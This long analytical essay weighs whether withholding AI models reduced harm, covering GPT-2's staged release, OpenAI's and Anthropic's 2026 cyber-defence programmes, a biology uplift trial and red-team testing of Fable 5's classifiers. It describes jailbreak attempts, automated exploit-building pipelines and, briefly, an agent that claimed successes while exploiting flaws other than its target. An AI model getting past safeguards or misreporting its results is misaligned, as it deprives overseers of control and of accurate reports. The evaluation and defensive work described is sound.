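The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. They prompted each version with a phrase about the greatest danger facing the world, collected about 50 outputs, and compared their vocabulary and topics with those of the source texts. The models picked up each ideology's language quickly, but made some odd mistakes. The white supremacist model, for example, briefly attacked Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos in its training data presented opposing arguments in order to rebut them. In a small test, an existing detector missed most of the fine-tuned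 text but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. The researchers therefore thought that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would reasonably justify suspicion.

This work shows that GPT-2 could produce propaganda in a given style. Extremist groups already had writers, and the study did not test whether the model's output would win recruits or compare it with what those writers produced.

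OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising harassment. Talk of misusing GPT-2 had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed the initial interest to press coverage of the announcement. The people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. A few announced explicit plans, but by November OpenAI had seen no sign of anyone writing code for the spam and phishing schemes being discussed.

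The evidence was thinner than this list of studies may suggest. The senior employee recalled a colleague pointing out in April that OpenAI had nowhere near enough research to make good release decisions. OpenAI had only four partner groups, so its own small policy team did most of the work.

### How much OpenAI really withheld

Other developers were building similar models throughout the nine months:

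- In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that they had trained specifically to write news. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda by humans. The team held back the largest version, but published the training code and sent the model to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he vetted them by searching for their names on Google. The team released the largest version to everyone in September.
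- In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had spent around 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of computing that Google gave him for free. He changed his mind about publishing, and his model turned out to be much weaker than he had thought.
- In August, the chip company NVIDIA published code for training a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, but kept the trained model private.
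- On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a full 1.5-billion-parameter copy. It generally performed slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model on standard tests and better than its second largest.
- In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and gave users more control over the result. They could ask, for example, for text in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories.

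Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded something similar to the largest GPT-2. The Brown copy appeared two days after OpenAI released its 774-million version, so for the last eleven weeks OpenAI was withholding a model while a near equivalent was free to download. The senior employee acknowledged that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release the largest version.

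During those months, the restriction could only stop people who were able to use a downloaded model but unable to train their own. Shevlane puts the computing cost of training one at $25,000 to $50,000. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000, while Salesforce researchers estimated $250,000. Even $250,000 would not have been much of an obstacle to a government. It would have deterred most trolls and small-time spammers, but they already had access to the smaller versions, so the restriction denied them only the improvement from one size to the next.

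OpenAI's decisions also seem to have shortened the delay. It published much of its code, which Leahy said gave him about 80% of what he needed. More importantly, some people copied GPT-2 because OpenAI would not let them study it properly. When Zellers' group asked for access, OpenAI offered a demonstration version of a smaller model, with no control over how it chose words, and the group found this too limited for their research. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it. Leahy, who described himself as a hacker, said putting something off limits made it more enticing.

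Google made copying cheaper. All three of these university projects used its cloud computing service, and Gokaslan said Google wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its chips. He and Cohen used about $500,000 worth of free computing, though he said most of it went to failed attempts. A developer estimating how long its head start will last should probably consider who might pay for a copy as well as how much it would cost.

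### What the absence of misuse means

OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse", which people have interpreted in very different ways. Its report does not estimate how much harm the staged release prevented.

OpenAI's caution probably does not explain the lack of visible misuse. Anyone could download the 355-million-parameter version from May and the 774-million-parameter version from August, and withholding cannot explain why versions already published were not visibly misused. If many people had been eager to flood the internet with fake news, they could have started with those. The delay might still have helped indirectly, by giving researchers time to build detectors and the public time to become more sceptical, as OpenAI hoped. But the detectors' successes were in tests, and Cornell's respondents were still fairly trusting in the autumn.

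Another possibility is that the danger was overstated. OpenAI partly accepted this in November, when it concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than it had thought. It was still difficult to make GPT-2 produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. The Decoder wrote in 2026 that the feared harms had not materialised by the time the full model came out. This doesn't mean that OpenAI should have foreseen that in February. Later models also need far less supervision, so GPT-2's record doesn't show that machine-written propaganda is harmless in general.

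Misuse may also have happened without anyone noticing. State-level groups are hard to observe, fake comments aren't marked as fake, and the available detectors worked worst on short texts. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 but gave no details of what those governments did with it.

The second explanation seems the most likely for ordinary spammers and trolls, at least over the nine months. They had access to fairly capable versions, and the ones OpenAI could observe did little except talk. We can conclude almost nothing from the evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals. The restriction was also least likely to stop these groups, and OpenAI expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills.

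### The effect on other developers

Several people involved thought GPT-2 mattered mainly as practice. The clearest example is Leahy's change of mind. He still leaned towards publishing after Jack Clark of OpenAI spoke to him about Russian disinformation. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, told him that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm. But the researcher argued that future developers might have something truly dangerous and would need to feel free to take their time. Leahy immediately agreed, because he did not want to become the famous case of someone who broke the norm.

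Several companies also held models back. Hugging Face, then a developer of chatbots, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues, although it thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated. Shevlane also lists models that Google, Microsoft and Facebook did not fully release, including a Microsoft language model with 17 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-2.

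This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the misuse record, but the companies' reasons are not always clear. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that releasing a large copy would have been unfair to OpenAI because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from it. The explanation that NVIDIA and Microsoft were responding to concerns about risk or bad publicity came from the senior OpenAI employee, who had reason to think his company's example had been influential. Shevlane could not interview the researchers behind the Google, Microsoft and Facebook models.

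Company procedures may have changed too. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the main AI companies, held a dinner to discuss when researchers should withhold their work. The guests disagreed on whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication. One guest, a senior figure at a major lab, had recently designed the lab's review process and was keen after the dinner to look into adding such a check.

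Universities were harder to influence than companies. Company managers can block a paper, and they employ lawyers and press officers who worry about the consequences. Academics mostly answer to no one about what they publish, and many resented waiting for a model that journalists got to try. Zellers thought withholding GPT-2 was the greatest danger, because researchers could not prepare defences against a model they could not study. His team had shown that a model built to write fake news was also good at spotting it. Other researchers doubted this would last, because attackers can adapt to a detector, and said platforms would also have to be willing to use one.

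A habit of caution is a benefit if later models are dangerous and companies hold them back for that reason, but in 2019 it could not reduce harm by itself. OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. An employee said the company learned of uses it had not anticipated, such as steering image generators. Staged release is supposed to produce this kind of information, though learning about a harmful use does not necessarily prevent it.

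### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently. The model had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and took over 100 times as much computing to train. The senior employee told Shevlane that OpenAI delayed the paper by some months, partly out of concern about speeding up the development of more general AI, and deliberately made it long and dull. The paper came out in May 2020. In June, OpenAI began to offer access through an interface while keeping the model on its own servers.

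The interface solved two of the problems with GPT-2's release. Outside researchers could study the model without receiving a copy they might leak, and OpenAI could restrict particular uses, for instance by vetting developers who wanted to build products, instead of withholding the model from everyone. One employee described the approach as "unfinished business from GPT-2".

GPT-3 stayed out of general circulation for much longer than GPT-2. As of February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained it, no open copy had appeared. Shevlane credits this mainly to the cost of training such a large model and the engineering skill required, which put reproducing the result beyond a student with a few free credits.

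However, the same interface also made GPT-3 famous. The paper had attracted little attention, but in July 2020 early users began posting examples of the model writing working software. Within roughly a week, mentions on Twitter rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. Leahy, by then a full-time AI researcher, believed that OpenAI had done great damage by showing everyone how well simply making models larger worked. If he is right, restricting access may have protected people from misuse of GPT-3 while the publicity encouraged others to build its successors.

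Shevlane assesses the GPT-3 restriction by how long it delayed copies of the model and how much control it gave OpenAI, neither of which measures the harm avoided. Readers generally could not tell GPT-3's fake news from real news, so an open copy could plausibly have let people do more harm than they could with GPT-2.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and did about six months of safety work, including testing, before launching it in March 2023. At launch, it reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content in internal tests. This is evidence of better safeguards, but it does not measure how much harm they prevented.

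## What partner-only programmes have recorded

OpenAI gave GPT-2 to four university groups to study, whereas the partner-only programmes of 2026 are meant to give defenders a head start in repairing their software. Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI, through Daybreak, have both published counts of what their models found. Anthropic also tracks how many flaws in open-source software the maintainers have fixed, so outsiders can follow much of the progress from discovery to repair.

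### How Project Glasswing works

When Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview mostly to organisations that build or maintain software many others depend on. The organisations it invited in June are based in over 15 countries and include suppliers of power, water, healthcare and hardware, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These new partners had to meet security requirements before they got the model.

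In its June announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, the head start ends between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, on the order of a thousand times as many as it had invited.

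Partners search their own code. Separately, Anthropic searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. A suspected flaw in open-source software goes through these steps:

1. Claude produces a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, judges whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report. Flaws of high or critical severity get priority.
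3. The maintainer receives the report privately. Anthropic also sends some candidates straight to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because they asked for them.
4. The maintainer publishes a fix. Anthropic normally waits 90 days after finding a flaw before it publishes the details, or about 45 days after the fix if that comes sooner.
5. Users install the fix. Anthropic does not count installations.

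### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The dashboard published by Anthropic (2026) shows the running totals, most recently for 2 November. They cover flaws of every severity.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
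| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and judged 6,009 valid. That is 94%, a high rate for an automated search, but "valid" includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. The firms also tend to review the most serious-looking candidates first, so the rate may differ among the 31,590 they had not reviewed.

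The firms confirmed over three times as many flaws as the 1,862 that maintainers have received through this route. Some of the difference is duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Most of the reports sent had no outside review, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives.

The patched share of reports doubled between May and November, and the number of patches rose more than sixfold. Part of the increase in the share probably comes from a change in counting rather than new patches. In November, Anthropic stopped counting many duplicate reports and some it had withdrawn, and the total number of reports fell below October's.

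Meanwhile, the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by roughly 149 a week and the number of patches by 23. Maintainers are fixing more flaws than before, but they are falling further behind.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers get before a flaw is published. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those fixes with Claude and probably misses some. And the people who fix open-source software were already overloaded, partly by a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

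The 90-day window no longer explains much, because every report made by 22 May was more than five months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, only 39% of the reports would have had a fix, unless many were duplicates. Undercounting could be part of the explanation, but the shortage of people seems to be the main one. Anthropic also said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers did patch, so it can't be used to predict how long the others will wait.

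The programme may have achieved a good deal even if the share of flaws patched is low. Maintainers should fix the most dangerous flaws first, and a few of those may matter more than thousands of obscure crashes. One now-patched flaw was in wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an attack on it that would have let someone forge the certificate of a bank's website, making a fake site look genuine. Another, which Anthropic found in the operating system OpenBSD, had been missed by human reviewers for 27 years, so they were unlikely to find it soon.

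However, most of the serious flaws were also unpatched in May, when Anthropic last gave a separate figure for them. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them, or 14%. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported.

### What partners found in their own software

The partners' results look better, mainly because a company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without waiting for a volunteer. Anthropic said that by late May, Glasswing partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

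Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla's figure is more useful for judging a head start because it counts fixes. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired, or for how many customers had installed the repairs.

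One result comes close to an outcome measure. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. This prevented a real loss if the bank's other checks would have missed the transfer. But it is a single anecdote about fraud detection, and an ordinary model might have given the bank the same help.

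### What outsiders could check

Anthropic publishes a ledger alongside the dashboard. Each entry begins as a hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description of a flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes it, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. This is a sensible way to let people check claims about flaws that are too dangerous to describe. A matching hash does not show that a flaw is real or serious, and the date given for each hash comes from Anthropic's own records.

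VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, has checked the ledger more than once. Its first check, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found 27 fixed flaws in June, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. Ten entries had passed the 90-day deadline with no details published. The ledger also omitted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, the only flaw with a public catalogue number that Anthropic had named when it launched the project. The dashboard's November list includes it.

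The ledger and the dashboard still did not match in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger against 421 on the dashboard. He suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger partly with AI and not reviewed it enough. He also noted that the ledger had received only two bulk updates, so delay may explain some of the gap. The other 219 patches may well exist, but outsiders could not confirm them from the ledger.

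The audit's results on severity are more damaging to the headline claims. Of the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers might be inclined to play down flaws in their own work, but Anthropic's reviewers had no such reason, and they also disagreed with many of the model's ratings. By Anthropic's own figures from May, they had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 62%. So a count of severe flaws that relies on Claude's ratings is probably too high by a third or more.

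Garrity also recounted the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl. Of Mythos's five findings in curl, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings in one project are too few to overturn a 94% rate based on thousands. But outside firms made the judgements behind that rate, and a maintainer knows best what the software is supposed to do.

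The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected on broader grounds in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the programme a "fantastic PR move", complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and said that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers replied that he could not know this without the missing data.

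Schneier's complaint about details was fair in June, and Garrity's audit suggests it was still partly fair in September. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold descriptions of unpatched flaws, and the dashboard now lists dozens of public records that name the software and the fault. Schneier's claim that Mythos is no better looks weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks, and Mozilla used it to find far more flaws in Firefox than Anthropic had found with an earlier Claude model.

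### OpenAI's Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. It expanded the programme on 22 June, with an emphasis on automating repairs as well as finding flaws (*Daybreak*, 2026). In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks on security work. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for finding and attacking flaws. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and makes them attest that their work is authorised.

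OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced and potentially dangerous security work, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised version in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. These rates mostly reflect how often the models refused. Differences in skill were smaller and more mixed. The specialised model did worse than Sol in one OpenAI test of finding flaws and writing them up, and OpenAI attributed this to the specialised model's shorter reports. Daybreak Red partners in August therefore mainly gained a model that would do work the public version refuses.

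That seems to have changed with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November. OpenAI says it beats the general model GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, including those Astra did not refuse. Only selected Daybreak Red customers have access so far, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla rated all 81 Firefox flaws the model found as high severity. It had fixed more than 60 findings by the launch, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

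The largest published test concerned the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most cloud servers and every Android phone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how it worked:

- One group of AI agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the code.
- A second group searched that code and returned 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
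- Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on isolated machines, and succeeded with 1,724 of them.
- A last group wrote exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. After OpenAI merged those that relied on the same flaw, 948 distinct flaws remained that could give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploitable flaw. Hacking competitions have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for one exploit of this kind. In an early run, human reviewers found that in 20 of 200 claimed successes the agent had exploited a flaw other than its target, so OpenAI added an independent check.

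Ten days after the scan began, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing fixes for another 43. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent them 304 critical findings with candidate patches by the launch. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. If that holds, Linux will avoid the kind of growing backlog shown on Anthropic's dashboard, but smaller projects may have nobody to do the same work.

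OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about what happens after flaws are reported, and has given no running total of patches across its programme. In *Patch the Planet*, its programme for open-source software, OpenAI works with the security company Trail of Bits, whose engineers confirm the models' strongest findings by hand. They estimated that GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to set up a testing laboratory that would have taken them at least several weeks.

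### Helping defenders and excluding everyone else

These records are good evidence that capable models helped defenders. Even if we halve the number of severe flaws and ignore every unreviewed report, Mozilla, Cloudflare and hundreds of open-source projects learned of real flaws in their software and fixed many of them.

These results are much weaker evidence that withholding the models from everyone else helped. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public in April, Mozilla could have found the same 271 flaws with it. Organisations outside the programme could also have searched their own code, and some have complained about being excluded. Nobody has counted how many flaws attackers would have exploited with the model before users installed the fixes, and attackers never exploit most of the flaws that researchers find.

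Going by these counts, a head start is most likely to have helped Firefox. Mozilla controls the browser and can send users a repair within weeks, so a head start of a few months is long enough to be useful. Open-source maintainers, by contrast, had patched about 12% of reported flaws nearly seven months after the project began. If attackers get an equivalent model in December, most of those flaws will still be unpatched.

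How much the repairs help also depends on the total number of flaws. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that are equally easy to find, and defenders fix 271 of them. An attacker whose model would have found ten at random will still find about seven. The repairs help much more if different models tend to find the same flaws first, because defenders will then have fixed the ones that attackers were about to find.

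GPT-6 Cyber found 81 severe flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had already searched it with several other models, so the earlier searches had missed many. But defenders would have fixed some of the flaws that Anthropic reported even without Glasswing. Anti-Abuse lists six flaws that OpenAI's models found in dnsmasq, a program that helps devices find addresses on a network, and at least two of them also appear on Anthropic's dashboard. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

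### How much public models could have found

Public models are the most obvious substitute for a restricted one. Anthropic says many of these models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they are less effective at exploiting them.

The best-known comparison comes from Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of nearly 6,000 of the browser's files with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In two weeks, the search found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Those 14 were almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities, about 12 times as many as Opus 4.6, but the two searches may have differed in time and computing power, so the ratio is a poor measure of the difference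 between the models.

The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was clearer for exploits. Ben Asher and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try to turn its Firefox findings into working attacks. It succeeded with two of them in several hundred attempts, and only after the researchers had switched off some of the browser's protections. Mythos Preview combined four flaws into an attack that got past the protections of both a browser and the operating system. If attackers are short of working exploits, rather than of flaws to exploit, withholding Mythos denied them more than a count of flaws would suggest.

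OpenAI's comparison is better controlled. On the same Linux testing system, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948, according to ETV Bharat. The older general model therefore found at most 166 of those 948, less than a fifth. That difference is large for a defender, who wants to fix every flaw, but it may matter much less to an attacker, who needs only one that works. The public version of Sol has safeguards, so an ordinary customer might get fewer than 166 exploits from it. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown.

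Defenders can also fix many flaws with public models. In the three weeks after Anthropic offered a scanning tool to business customers, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times the number of patches the open-source effort had recorded by November. Anthropic says this is because businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes depend on volunteers and a slower process of private disclosure. That explanation is probably right, and it suggests that the number of repairs has lately depended less on the model's skill than on who is responsible for making them.

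The dashboard doesn't show how much Mythos Preview added, because it combines findings from several Claude models without a breakdown. In May, Anthropic credited all 23,019 candidates to Mythos Preview. The November total covers discoveries since November 2025 by Mythos Preview, other models of its class and other Claude models. Some of the 629 patches may therefore fix flaws that a publicly available model found.

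Restricting the model also gives much less protection against a flaw once its fix is public, because anyone can study the fix to learn what was wrong. OpenAI expects that less capable models may also be able to write exploits for disclosed flaws. Its researchers already advise assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary user account on an out-of-date system has full control of it, Help Net Security reported. An organisation that installs updates slowly could therefore be in more danger while many fixes are being released than it was before, even if no attacker gets access to Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber.

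Outsiders could test how much the restricted models added. When Anthropic reveals a finding, it normally publishes the exact version of the code that contained the flaw. Researchers could give that version to a public model, with the same budget for every attempt, and count how many of the revealed flaws it finds and can exploit. They would have to use models whose training ended before the fixes became public and keep them off the internet, since a model might otherwise recall or look up the answer. The revealed flaws are the ones that got through review and disclosure first, so they are not a random sample. But the test would give a direct estimate of how many flaws an attacker with a public model could have found anyway.

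## Controlled tests of uplift and of safeguards

Comparing two models on the same code measures what the models can do by themselves. Many of the attacks that worry developers also need a person who can understand the model's answers and carry them out. A restriction prevents such an attack only if the model would have given that person real uplift and the restriction keeps them from getting it. Researchers can test both conditions without waiting for an attack. They can test the first by giving some people the model and others only a search engine, and the second by paying experts to try to defeat the safeguards.

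### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The few earlier studies of AI and hands-on laboratory work were tiny or brief. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, a randomised trial that ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues overestimated this trial's results.

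The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to work out, without instruction, how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, and to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

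The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapies.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
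| The same, counting only people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Later statistical estimate for the three core tasks | | | 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) |
| Later statistical estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Four successes against five are too few to show that the models did not help. The interval in the first row is consistent with a model cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

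The researchers had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. As a result, if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled completion rate.

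Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. Pooling makes sense because it also uses partial progress by people who never finished the sequence. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance. If we apply the estimate for the core tasks to the internet group's 6.6%, AI adds about two completions for every hundred novices, with an interval from two fewer to nine more.

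Partial progress also suggests a modest benefit. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher success rate. Those with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model. Perhaps text is a poor way to learn manual skills, or perhaps novices don't know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. If the second explanation is right, the same models could help a trained biologist much more.

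One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with its stricter tier of protections. Because the trial used models without safety classifiers and let participants switch freely to other companies' models, it gives a fair estimate of the most help that such protections could have denied a novice in the laboratory. The models probably gave some help, but not much. The protections could still have been worthwhile, because for a harm as large as an epidemic, two more capable people in every hundred who try would be a serious increase.

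These results don't set an upper limit on what later models can do. Participants began with models that were current in June 2025 and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and they expect novices to get better at using the models. An attacker could also work for longer than the 156 hours the sessions allowed. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a real project would be harder.

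### Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5

A year after the trial began, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made the stronger claim that, without safeguards, the newer Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological work. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted.

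When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it explained the two thresholds it uses for these risks. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could do the work of the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had passed the first threshold but not the second. It called the judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on previous models.

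One of the tests behind Anthropic's concern involved predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company's newest models did better than specialised protein models, although they had not been trained for the task. This is impressive, but it measures what a model can do on a computer. Hong's trial is a good reason not to assume that a person with the model will do as well in a laboratory.

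That objection is weaker for the people Anthropic has in mind. A well-resourced group would have trained scientists, who can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. So the company's claim is compatible with the trial, which studied weaker models and less skilled users. But the claim rests on Anthropic's own assessment. To measure the uplift, someone would have to compare experts who use the model with similar experts who don't.

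When the outside reviewers at MCNAIR examined the September rating, they urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants, develop new tests for the second threshold with third parties, and commission independent risk assessments. As far as they knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for that threshold in May.

### What Fable 5's safeguards withstood

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are useful for testing the other condition because they are the same model with and without a set of safeguards, which developers rarely offer. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers that check both users' requests and the model's answers. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier AI models. When a classifier fires, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

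Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes the product more annoying, but someone who gets slightly past the boundary should reach only material in the margin, which is still some distance from anything dangerous.

Fable 5's safeguards seem to work very well against people who simply ask for help with hacking. Anthropic reported that on tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore removed most of the newer model's advantage on these tests. Opus 4.8 still answered, however, so the safeguards can deny an attacker only the newer model's additional capability.

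Anthropic also reported that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on how many sessions the safeguards disrupt, not an error rate. The figure is even less useful for judging security. If one session in 10,000 came from an attacker, catching all of those sessions instead of none would raise it by only 0.01 percentage points.

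A better measure is how often the safeguards fail when someone is trying to defeat them. An external partner, which Anthropic did not name, sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known bypass techniques. But these were single requests, and a determined attacker would keep trying and adapt to each refusal.

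Anthropic therefore offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. According to the company's broader figure, reported by Quartz (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations spent thousands of hours testing before launch and also found none.

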